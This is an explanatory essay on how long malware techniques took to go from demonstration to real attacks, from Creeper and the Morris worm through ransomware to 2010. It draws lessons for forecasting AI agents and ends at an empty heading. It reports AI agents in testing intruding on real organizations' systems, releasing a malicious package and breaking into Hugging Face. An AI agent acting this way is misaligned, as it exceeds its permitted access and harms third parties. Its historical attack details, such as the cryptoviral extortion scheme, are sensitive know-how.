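# How long malware techniques take to get from demonstration to real attacks, and what that implies for AI agents

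## What counts as a demonstration, and what counts as real use

Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over computers without their owners' consent. Security researchers often build a new kind first, in a laboratory, to show that an attack is possible. Criminals and spies may take up the idea within weeks, after decades or, as far as anyone knows, never. Sometimes they have the idea before the researchers do. These intervals matter to people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence, who have to judge how soon the dangerous things AI systems do in tests will happen outside them.

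The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the research, reports that AI has done better in hacking tests and competitions, and describes new evidence of attackers using AI in real operations. It also cautions that test scores can be too high if a model saw the answers in training, or too low if the testers fail to bring out what it can do.

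Events in 2026 made the question more pressing. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reported that the break-in happened during security testing by OpenAI. In November, Google's threat analysts described a criminal system nicknamed exploit_agent, which worked on its own but left conspicuous traces, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

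The interval also matters because defenders need time to respond. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) compared the dates when five kinds of attack were first noticed with the dates of the first patents against them, and concluded that people should expect two to three years without an effective product. An attack that follows its demonstration by six months falls well within that period.

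### The vocabulary

A *proof of concept* is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, built to inform rather than harm. A technique is *in the wild* once someone uses it against real systems without their owners' consent. In *What is Wild?*, Gordon traced that phrase to Dave Chess of IBM, who used it informally in 1990 or 1991 for viruses that people ran into. Most other viruses existed only in researchers' collections, known as the "zoo".

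A *virus* copies itself by attaching to another program. A *worm* needs no host program and copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular piece of software, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run, outside the maker's control.

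### Where a test ends and an attack begins

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Its criteria, set out in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, require reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, as do attacks on honeypots, the decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning and security research do not count, and neither does a public proof of concept, which "does not automatically indicate the vulnerability has been or will be exploited".

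When Joe Wells of IBM compiled the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation, in the 1990s, he had to decide what evidence to accept. He accepted a report only if the specialist who sent it had received a sample and positively identified it. The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995) names 197 viruses, 106 of which were each reported by at least two of its sixteen participants.

Reports of AI attacks rarely have that much evidence behind them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. Its compilers grade 146 as confirmed, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The comparison with viruses is a little unfair, because a virus spreads and several people can encounter the same one, while a break-in often has a single victim. Dating a first use requires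 direct evidence from a victim, an investigator or an AI provider, not just an attacker's claim.

AI agents create a new difficulty for CISA's distinction between demonstration and real use. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The prompt had described an offline simulation, but the models had internet access. One incident included the release of a malicious Python package.

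Those intrusions were real because the owners had not permitted them, but nobody intended them. An *autonomous incident* is real harm or intrusion by an AI agent that no person intended. The Hugging Face break-in appears to be one as well. Such incidents are dated separately and do not count as malicious use. Google's case does count as malicious use because people deployed that system with hostile intent.

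### Four dates, and which two to use

A *technique* is a general way of attacking, such as encrypting files for ransom. Each one has four dates, some of which may still lie in the future. Take an invented technique, stealing documents from the memory of office printers:

1. The idea appears in print. A columnist speculates about it in 2002.
2. Someone gives the first working demonstration. A university team does it on stage in 2006.
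3. The first recorded malicious use follows. A thief robs a law firm this way in 2011.
4. The first mass harm comes last. A gang empties the printers of thousands of offices in 2017.

Fifteen years passed from the column to the gang, eleven from the demonstration to the gang, and five from the demonstration to the law firm. All three figures are correct, and people quote each kind as "the time from research to attack". Anyone who wants to show that the world had a long time to prepare can choose the first.

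From here on, *lag* means the time from the first public working demonstration to the first recorded malicious use, which was five years for the printers. A demonstration is a good starting point because it is clear whether it works, and because demonstrations are what forecasters have to go on for AI agents. An idea in print is a poor starting point because writers imagine many things, and the date depends on how generously one reads them. Mass harm is a poor end point because someone has to decide how much harm is "mass". Under this definition, one petty theft ends the lag, so a short lag does not mean that serious damage came quickly.

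Even a careful article can give inconsistent dates for a real technique. Elovici and Rokach give two dates for the first report of phishing, the theft of passwords through fraudulent messages. In their text they settle on 1996, when thieves were stealing America Online accounts. In their table of milestones they list 1987 and cite a conference paper on system security from "a hacker's perspective". The nine-year difference seems to come from counting a description in the table and a crime in the text.

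### What the record leaves out

Histories of malware cover the malware that somebody used. Gordon (1999), in *Virus Writers*, put the number of viruses spreading in the wild in October 1993 at 71, out of about 3,200 known. By May 1999 the figures were roughly 150 and 30,000, or one in two hundred. Some virus writers sent their proofs of concept only to antivirus researchers, because they wanted to show they could write them but didn't want them to spread. Gordon's figures count individual viruses, many of which share a technique, so they don't show what fraction of *techniques* go unused. They do show that the malware people used can be a small and unrepresentative share of what was written.

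A technique with no recorded use so far is a *censored case*. We know only that its lag is at least as long as the technique's present age. If the printer attack had never been used, for example, its lag in December 2026 would be "at least twenty years". Recording the lag as exactly twenty years would be wrong, and leaving the case out would make the typical lag look too short. Statisticians have methods for including such cases in the calculation.

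Secrecy has the opposite effect. Arthur (2013) reported in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants* that the security firm Symantec had found a 2005 version of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. That version had stayed out of public view for about eight years. Another sabotage program, fast16, became public only in April 2026. CNews' *Один из самых старых вредоносов АНБ США искажал результаты ядерных симуляций* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, attributes it to the US National Security Agency and describes its purpose as slowing a nuclear programme by falsifying engineering calculations. Other programs like these may still be undiscovered.

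Even ordinary outbreaks are recorded late. Gordon estimated that a virus could take two or three months to get from a user's machine onto the WildList. Researchers also heard less about viruses that antivirus products removed cleanly, because users had little reason to call the vendor about them. The true first use of a technique can therefore be earlier than the recorded one but not later, and any delay in recording makes the measured lag too long by the same amount.

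If the true first use came before any public demonstration, the lag is negative. If it emerged that a spy agency had been attacking printers since 2004, the lag would change from plus five years to minus two, even though nothing that happened to the law firm would be different. Negative lags also occur outside espionage. Gordon found that most new variants of macro viruses, which travel inside documents, were already spreading by the time researchers discovered them. This is a problem for forecasters because it means that the lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence of safety.

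### Why a working attack may go unused

Most of the lag comes after a demonstration has succeeded, so real use must depend on more than whether a technique is possible. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) helps identify what else is needed by dividing the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. *Performance* is how well it does it, including its reliability, its cost, and its advantage over the tools attackers already have. *Observed use* is whether people actually use it that way.

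The framework fits the four dates fairly well. The idea in print matches a preliminary step, risk identification, because someone has to think of a misuse before anyone can test for it. The first working demonstration establishes plausibility, though Goldstein and Sastry would accept slightly less, such as success at a closely related task. First malicious use and mass harm both count as observed use and differ in frequency. Performance has no single date. It covers the period between demonstration and first use, when a technique that has worked once may or may not become practical enough for attackers to use.

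Skipping that stage leads to bad forecasts. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew attention from policymakers and the press. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the study had not checked whether a search engine would have worked as well. Similarly, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) cites research in which three models readily complied with harmful requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks.

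Real use can also take a form that nobody tested. US analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that the stages in their scheme overlap in practice, and that it deals mainly with people using AI and less with agents that act by themselves. The scheme therefore fits autonomous incidents poorly.

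A technique that works well may still go unused if it lacks an *enabling condition*, which is something attackers need from the wider world to profit from it, such as an untraceable means of payment. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition for profit as E{G} − C > 0. E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting failed attempts, and C is the full cost, including finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest step. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the reversible payment and sends the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules, not passwords, limits the business.

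An attack can also be impractical because good targets are too hard to find. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs to succeed once in 20 tries, they must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but that learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the knowledge is worth.

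These arguments explain why so many demonstrated techniques never lead to real attacks, but they hold only for the costs of their time. Ransomware, which Herley mentions in passing as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups, became a very large criminal business. An AI agent that could cheaply look up the names of a million people's dogs would also change the calculation for guessing passwords. A long lag may therefore end abruptly because some other cost has fallen, even if the technique itself hasn't improved.

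### Techniques and single flaws

Security companies also publish figures for how fast attackers move once a particular vulnerability becomes public, but these shouldn't be averaged with the lags for techniques. A technique such as ransomware may use a long series of vulnerabilities, each of them a mistake in, for example, one version of one file-transfer program. When a new flaw appears, a ransomware gang already knows whom to attack and how to collect the money, so it needs only the exploit. The first people to try a new technique have to work out all of that too, so its lag is likely to be longer. A patch can also close a vulnerability for good on the machines that receive it, while few techniques have a comparable fix.

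The gap between open-weight and closed AI models can also be mistaken for the time until criminals do what the best closed model can do today. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The paper distinguishes this gap between releases from the time an attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute and from the time until an actual attack. A gang could have a capable model on its own machines, where no provider can monitor it, and take another two years to find a profitable use for it.

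## Viruses and worms from laboratory to outbreak, 1971 to 1988

The theory of self-copying machines is older than computer networks. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself: a description of its own design, a part that builds whatever the description specifies, and a part that copies the description into the new machine. His colleague Arthur Burks published the full construction in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The work concerned logic and biology and could not have been used to attack a computer, so in the history of malware it counts only as the publication of an idea.

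### Creeper

In 1971, some twenty years after von Neumann's lectures, Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, a program that moved from computer to computer by itself. He wrote it at BBN, an engineering firm that worked on ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe how Creeper would start printing a file on one machine, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, transfer itself there and start running again. It also printed the message "I'm the Creeper: catch me if you can."

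Ray Tomlinson, a colleague of Thomas, explained Creeper's purpose in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014). BBN was building a system that would let a program run on whichever computer was least busy or already held the data, and Creeper demonstrated the idea. Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving, and a second program, Reaper, to find and shut down any copies. Creeper could have visited 28 machines at most. Their operators had agreed to the work, and BBN ran Creeper only a few times.

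Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, objects to calling Creeper the first malware, as popular histories often do, because it did no harm and had the operators' full cooperation. Creeper didn't really demonstrate an attack either, because the machines it visited ran software designed to accept travelling programs, so it never had to break into them.

### The worm that got loose at Xerox

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than a hundred Alto computers shared a local network. Many sat idle all night, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one large computer. They called their programs worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Each worm ran in segments, one per machine. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another was an alarm clock that telephoned people, and a third tested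 the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

A segment looked for an idle machine by sending a short query to each network address in turn, working upwards from its own. Unused Altos ran a memory test, and the test program replied that the machine was free. The segment then asked the Alto to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. Segments sent each other regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the rest found a replacement. Nobody could take over an Alto remotely, because the machine had to accept the request to restart. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code for writing to local disks, so that colleagues would trust the worms.

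One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to exercise this mechanism, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. They guessed that a copy of the worm had become corrupted while being sent between machines, so that each new segment crashed as it started and the worm went on looking for another machine. Some of the Altos were behind locked doors. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that told every segment to quit. It stopped the worm but left 100 dead machines around the building. They later wrote a "worm watcher", which could shut down any worm that grew past a set limit.

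This was an accident on Xerox's own network, so it can't be used to date a real attack. It came more than six years before the first large internet worm, which failed in a similar way because its rule for deciding when to make another copy worked badly in unforeseen conditions.

### Cohen's viruses

On 3 November 1983 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, thought of an experiment with a self-copying program for a weekly security seminar. Len Adleman, his adviser, named it a "virus". Irvin Reed, another adviser, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *A University Professor’s ‘Startling’ Experiments Began It All* that some of the faculty had suspected the idea was a "will-o'-the-wisp" and demanded that Cohen develop it.

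*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes the first virus, which took eight hours to write for a shared university computer running Unix. Cohen hid it in a new program that drew diagrams of a user's files, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. When someone ran the program, the virus ran with that person's access rights and could infect their other programs. Once an administrator ran an infected program, the attacker had full control of the machine. As a precaution, Cohen triggered each infection by hand and did no damage. In five trials, the attacker gained full control in under 30 minutes on average, with the fastest taking less than five minutes and the slowest less than an hour. Cohen had expected the attack to succeed, but not that quickly.

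The administrators responded by banning further security experiments. Cohen eventually got two weeks in July 1984 on a Univac computer that enforced the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of military rules meant to stop secrets leaking from higher security levels to lower ones. Those rules allow information, including viruses, to move upwards. Someone who had never used that kind of machine needed 26 hours of computer time to produce a virus, which crossed from a lower level to a higher one in front of about ten people. Both this virus and the earlier one used only the access that the rules permitted, without exploiting a bug in either system.

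Cohen then measured how people on two systems shared programs. On the busier one, a virus starting from a system account would have reached 160 users on average, and one starting from an ordinary account would have reached 24 over about ten hours. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as anyone announced them, so a virus from an ordinary account could quickly reach a system account and spread more widely.

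Cohen also argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no program can detect every virus. He supposed that there was a detector D that, given any program P, always correctly returns true if P infects other programs and false if it does not. He then considered a program C that contains D and runs it on C itself.

- If D(C) is true, C does nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
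- If D(C) is false, C infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D was wrong.

Either way D makes a mistake, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Cohen pointed out that a suitable check can still detect any *particular* virus, for example by looking for a line of text that the virus always contains. The virus's author can then change the line, and the defender has to write a new check. Antivirus software can also be useful even if it misses some viruses and raises some false alarms, and the proof doesn't limit how good it can be in practice.

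Cohen's later Unix virus was seven lines long and took fifteen minutes to write, so the difficulty of writing viruses does not explain why they took so long to appear outside the laboratory.

### Elk Cloner and Brain

Rich Skrenta, a 15-year-old in the United States, had already released a virus called Elk Cloner in February 1982, 21 months before Cohen's seminar, according to A2Central's *Author of Elk Cloner Apple II Virus Interviewed* (2012). It infected the Apple II, the dominant home computer of the time. A machine that started up from an infected floppy disk kept the virus in memory and copied it to any clean disk whose contents the user listed. Every fiftieth start-up from an infected disk displayed a poem by Skrenta. He called the virus "some dumb little practical joke" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The father of the virus* (2007).

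Brain, generally regarded as the first virus for the IBM PC, came from a Lahore software company run by the brothers Basit and Amjad Farooq Alvi. WeLiveSecurity's *Flashback Wednesday Pakistani Brain* (2017) gives the usual date, 19 January 1986, and notes that some experts have questioned the brothers' authorship. Amjad Alvi puts the release later. In BuzzFeed News' *The Story of the World's First Free-Range Computer*, he recalls leaving an infected disk at a hospital in Quetta in the autumn of 1986 and getting the first phone call about it two years later. By May 1988 the virus had reached a newspaper in Providence, Rhode Island. *How Two Pakistani Brothers Created the World's First PC Virus* (Bhattarai, 2021) describes how a reporter there tried to print an article and found that her disk's label had changed to "(c) Brain".

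The motive is uncertain too. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, repeated a report in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that Brain was a warning to people who copied software illegally. In an interview described in Help Net Security's *Brain*, the brothers said they had wanted to test the security of the PC's new operating system, and had put their phone numbers in the code because they meant no harm.

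This kind of program spread easily on floppy disks. GAO observed that early PCs gave every user access to everything, left the programs that ran the machine unprotected, and were often in offices where people shared disks. An office could clean its computers and then reinfect them from a forgotten disk, so outbreaks could last for months or years.

### The Morris worm

By late 1988 the internet connected roughly 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government sites. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a machine at MIT to disguise its origin. The appeal ruling in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), lists four ways the worm got into computers. It used a debugging feature in the standard mail program that let outsiders send commands along with the mail, and which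 many sites had left switched on. It also exploited a flaw in a directory service by sending more text than the service had room for, so that the excess overwrote part of the running program. The third method was guessing passwords, trying variations on users' names and then lists of common words. Finally, it used "trusted hosts", an arrangement in which computers accept one another's users without asking for a password.

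Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, one of the infected sites, reconstructed the rest of the attack in *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). The worm first sent a short starter program to its victim. The starter then fetched versions of the main program for the two families of computer the worm could infect. The main program deleted its own files from the disk to make itself harder to find, searched the machine for the addresses of other computers, and repeated the process on them.

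Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, which meant limiting it to one copy per machine, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. A defender could have kept it out by programming a computer to answer yes every time. In the court's account, Morris therefore had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He also expected machines to be shut down every week or two, which would remove any extra copies.

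Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in a single night. If all had got through, a rule of keeping one copy in seven would have left about 32 extra copies. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for the processor rose to 100 on a type of machine where it was usually below 10 overnight.

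Spafford, working from the worm's code, also blames the one-in-seven rule, under which one copy in seven skipped the check and never looked for others again. He adds that the other copies caused trouble too. They did check, but a copy that was due to quit first kept guessing passwords for a while. On a heavily loaded machine the check could also fail, which left still more copies running.

Spafford found nothing in the code that could halt the worm, so Morris had no equivalent of Xerox's emergency packet. When Morris saw what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the instructions took more than a day to get through. Programmers at Berkeley had published a first remedy by five in the morning on Thursday 3 November, and most sites were clean by Friday evening.

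The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 computers. GAO traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford's estimate of under 5 per cent of the internet's machines also implies fewer than 3,000. The lower range seems more likely because it is based on replies from many sites, while the 6,000 figure is based on MIT alone.

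A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause damage. The court ruled that they only had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorization. It accepted that the worm's purpose was to show how poor network security was, though Spafford thought the motive could not be known from the evidence available at the time. If the court was right about the purpose, the first big internet attack was itself a proof of concept carried out on other people's machines.

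The defence had depended on volunteers who happened to know one another. After another break-in on 29 November, the Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate responses to future emergencies.

### How long did it take?

The answer depends heavily on which demonstration and which outbreak one picks.

| Technique | Demonstration | Use outside the laboratory | Interval |
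|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Creeper, 1971 | Morris worm, November 1988 | about 17 years |
| Worm | Xerox worms, first report, May 1980 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 8 years 6 months |
| Worm | Xerox worms, journal article, March 1982 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Virus | Cohen, November 1983 | Brain, January 1986 | 2 years 2 months |
| Virus | Cohen, November 1983 | Brain, autumn 1986 | just under 3 years |
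| Virus | Cohen, November 1983 | Elk Cloner, February 1982 | minus 1 year 9 months |

For worms, the most defensible figure is eight and a half years, from the publication of the Xerox work in 1980 to the Morris worm in 1988. Creeper is a poor starting point because it ran only a handful of times on cooperating machines, and few people outside the project would have learned anything about attacks from it. The better-known 1982 article is too late, because *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) had already made the Xerox work public and offered the full paper to anyone who asked. Even the 1980 date gives the demonstration slightly too much credit, because the Xerox worms showed that a program could spread and maintain itself across a network, but Morris had to add a way to break into machines.

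For viruses the lag is negative, because Skrenta's Elk Cloner came before Cohen's work. Elk Cloner was a schoolboy's joke, and by the Alvis' account Brain was also harmless in intent, but both count because they ran without the owners' consent. Leaving out Elk Cloner as a joke would give a lag of two years from Cohen to Brain, but the same reasoning would exclude Brain. If only deliberate destruction counts, the lag could be measured to the Lehigh virus of 1987, which GAO describes as wiping a computer's files after infecting four disks. That is about four years after Cohen, though Skrenta would still have had the idea first, without any help from research.

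The main obstacle to real attacks before the late 1980s was the small number of connected computers. GAO counted about 200 computers on the internet in 1982, 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989. A worm that infected a tenth of them, as at MIT, would have hit about 20 machines in 1982 and 2,000 in 1987. The computers had also become more alike. One Berkeley researcher estimated that three-quarters of those on the internet ran some version of Unix, so the same few flaws gave access to many machines. Viruses could spread without a network, on shared floppy disks.

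The size of an outbreak depended more on the number of targets than on when the technique was first tried. Skrenta needed only some friends with Apple IIs, and a worm could have spread in 1987 if anyone had chosen to release one. Because so few people were involved, the exact dates depended a good deal on chance. None of these programs needed a way to collect money from victims. Skrenta wanted a laugh, and Morris, in the court's view, wanted to make a point.

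## Ransomware from 1989 to 2013

Ransomware is malware that blocks access to someone's files or computer so that an attacker can demand payment to restore it. Unlike Morris or Skrenta, a ransomware gang has to collect money from strangers, often in other countries, without getting caught, so it depends on payment systems as well as software. The first attempt at a ransomware attack came more than six years before researchers demonstrated how to carry one out properly.

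### The AIDS disks

Between 8 and 12 December 1989, someone in London posted several thousand floppy disks, labelled as containing information about AIDS, to computer users in Britain, the rest of Europe, Africa and Australia (Virus Bulletin, 1990). Solomon, Nielson and Meldrum (1989) found that the sender had used at least two mailing lists, one of 7,000 readers of the magazine PC Business World and one of 3,000 names from a 1988 AIDS conference in Stockholm. A Mr Ketema had rented the magazine's list, saying he wanted to send leaflets about software written in Nigeria.

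The disk contained a questionnaire that estimated the user's risk of catching the disease, but it also contained a *Trojan horse*, a harmful program disguised as something useful. The program counted how often the computer restarted. At about the ninetieth restart, it scrambled the names of most files, hid the files and filled the rest of the hard disk. A notice then told the user that a software lease had expired. Renewal cost $189 for 365 uses or $378 for the lifetime of the hard disk, payable by banker's draft, cashier's cheque or international money order posted to the PC Cyborg Corporation at a post office box in Panama. A leaflet in the envelope had given these prices and warned that the computer would "stop functioning normally" if the user didn't pay. Solomon and colleagues thought a court might have to decide whether this was blackmail or debt collection.

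The damage was easy to undo because the Trojan left the contents of the files alone. It replaced each character in a file's name using a fixed table, so that E became 8 and T became 6, for example. Every copy contained the same table, which served as the key, so anyone who took one copy apart could repair every victim's computer. Solomon and colleagues printed the table and a nine-line program that reversed it. Jim Bates, who analysed the disk for Virus Bulletin, wrote one tool to remove the Trojan and another to recover the files.

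Solomon and colleagues doubted that many people would pay. The scheme seemed so crude, given the money spent on it, that they wondered whether the real ransom note was still to come. British prosecutors eventually charged Joseph Popp, an American biologist. The court suspended his trial because of his bizarre behaviour and found him unfit to plead, according to WeLiveSecurity's *A Trojan Anniversary* (2009).

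### A lock that only the attacker can open

Around 1995, Adam Young of Columbia University and Moti Yung of IBM began to consider how damaging malicious software could become. They knew about the AIDS Trojan, and they wanted a virus with the same hold on a computer as the creature in the film *Alien* that clamps itself to a man's face and can't be removed safely. They never found one, but *Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 1996) described something close, a virus whose damage only its author could repair.

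The obstacle for ransomware was that victims can examine any program on their own computers and find the key that unlocks their files if the program contains it. The AIDS Trojan had this weakness, and so did One-Half, a virus that gradually encrypted the hard disk but kept the key in its own code.

Public-key encryption avoids the problem by using two keys. The public key locks data, and only the matching private key unlocks it. The virus can carry the public key openly while the attacker keeps the private key at home. The attack, which Young and Yung called *cryptoviral extortion*, works like this:

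1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the virus.
2. On each computer, the virus generates a new random key, K, and encrypts the files with it.
3. The virus encrypts K with the public key, then erases K and the original files.
4. A message gives the victim the encrypted copy of K and a way to contact the attacker.
5. The victim sends the ransom and the encrypted copy of K. The attacker decrypts K with the private key and sends it back.
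6. The victim uses K to decrypt the files.

Encrypting the files directly with the public key would have been simpler but slow, and the attacker would have had to give the first victim who paid the private key. That victim could then have published it for everyone else. Because each computer gets a new K, one victim's key is useless to the others. In 1989, dismantling one copy of the program was enough to free every victim, but dismantling a copy of this virus reveals only the public key, which can't decrypt the files.

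Young and Yung also showed that the attacker's advantage depends on the victim's computing power being limited. A victim with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public key and undo anything the attacker could undo. In practice that takes far too long if the key is long enough and the attacker makes no mistakes, but a victim with a recent backup doesn't need the key.

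They built the virus and tested it on a Macintosh, taking care to keep it contained. It was just under 7,000 bytes long, used a 512-bit public key, and took about twelve seconds to attack, more than half of which it spent generating random numbers. They published its performance but not its code. They also warned against building strong encryption into operating systems without controlling which programs could use it, because viruses could then be smaller and faster, and virus writers "would not even have to understand cryptography".

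The paper was weaker on how the attacker would get paid. In the basic version, the victim telephones the attacker and pays "a suitable ransom", which would make the attacker fairly easy to find. Young and Yung had a better method for an attacker who wanted information instead of money. The victim could encrypt the file the attacker demanded, so that only the attacker could read it, and post it on a public bulletin board. They also imagined a virus that would search a computer for electronic money, which hardly existed yet, and lock all of it until the victim gave up half.

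Young and Yung (2017) recount the idea's "birth, neglect, and explosion" in an article also called *Cryptovirology*. They recall that people at the 1996 conference found the work innovative but "somewhat vulgar". Over the following years, some people told them the attack was pointless because it gained the attacker no more than wiping the disk would, and others said no victim would ever pay. They published a book on the subject in 2004, and a reviewer who had himself written about viruses judged it of "little practical use" to serious students of malware.

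Young and Yung are not neutral about the neglect of their own work. The sceptics guessed that no victim would pay, and they were wrong. But they had some grounds for doubt in the 1990s, because, as Young and Yung themselves point out, a typical home computer was then online only while its owner dialled in to check email.

### Gpcode, 2004 to 2011

In December 2004, Russian banks, estate agents and advertising agencies began to find documents they couldn't open. *Blackmailer*, a 2006 account by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, covers the first eighteen months of Gpcode, the program responsible. Gpcode's author began with a home-made cipher, which the company's analysts broke easily, and moved to a somewhat harder one in June 2005. The author first charged 1,000 roubles for a decoder, but would settle for 500, or about $20, and later raised the price to 2,000. Victims paid into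 an account at Yandex, a Russian web company with its own payment service.

The company estimated that Gpcode's author studied encryption for about six months before switching to RSA, the best-known public-key system. An RSA public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. The number in the first RSA version of Gpcode was 56 bits long, or about 17 digits, which a home computer can factor almost instantly. Schneier on Security's *New Directions in Malware* (2006) noted that the figure was "not a typo". The author then repeatedly lengthened the key.

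| First seen | Key length | How analysts recovered files |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 56 bits | Broke the encryption |
| April 2006 | 67 bits | Broke the encryption |
| Early June 2006 | 260 bits | Broke the key in under five minutes |
| Early June 2006 | 330 bits | Broke the key after ten hours' work |
| June 2006 | 660 bits | Used the author's programming mistakes |
| June 2008 | 1,024 bits | Restored deleted originals, then compared pairs of files |
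| November 2010 | 1,024 bits | No method found |

Kaspersky Lab estimated that an ordinary computer would need thirty years to break the 660-bit key, yet it released a cure on the day the new version appeared and called the method a trade secret. Two years later, Kaspersky Lab's *Gpcode* explained that the malware's author had implemented the encryption badly.

The 1,024-bit version avoided those errors. Kaspersky Lab appealed for help in breaking the key and estimated that it would take 15 million computers about a year, which Schneier on Security's *Kaspersky Labs Trying to Crack 1024-bit RSA* called far too optimistic. But victims could recover files without the key, because Gpcode wrote each encrypted file as a new one and deleted the original, which stayed on the disk until something overwrote it. Kaspersky Lab (2008) therefore recommended a free program for recovering lost photographs.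 By the end of the month, the company had also found a way to decrypt files by comparing an encrypted file with an intact copy. This probably worked because Gpcode's random-number generator was so poor that nearly all the files on a computer shared 256 keys, so what an analyst learned from one file applied to many others.

The November 2010 version overwrote the original files. It combined a 1,024-bit RSA key with AES, a strong standard cipher, and Kaspersky Lab's *GpCode-like Ransomware Is Back* compared its effect to permanent deletion. In March 2011 another version did almost exactly what Young and Yung had described. It generated a new AES key on the victim's computer, using Windows' built-in encryption functions, and encrypted that key with the criminals' public key. Kaspersky Lab's *Ransomware* offered no remedy except backups or pulling out the power cable before the program finished.

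### Locking the screen instead

Most extortionists of the time didn't use encryption. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", programs that stopped people from using their computers. Later blockers displayed a fake police notice that accused the user of a crime, such as pirating music, and demanded a fine. Victims could remove them with security software and lose nothing, so the fraud depended on fear and embarrassment.

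It still paid well. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that one gang made €43,750, about $54,000, in a single day in May 2012. The gangs collected payment through prepaid vouchers such as Ukash, Paysafecard and, in the United States, MoneyPak. A victim bought a voucher with cash in a shop and typed its code into the computer, and the gang could then spend the money. The gangs therefore didn't depend on credit-card companies, which could cut off sellers of fake antivirus software.

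### CryptoLocker

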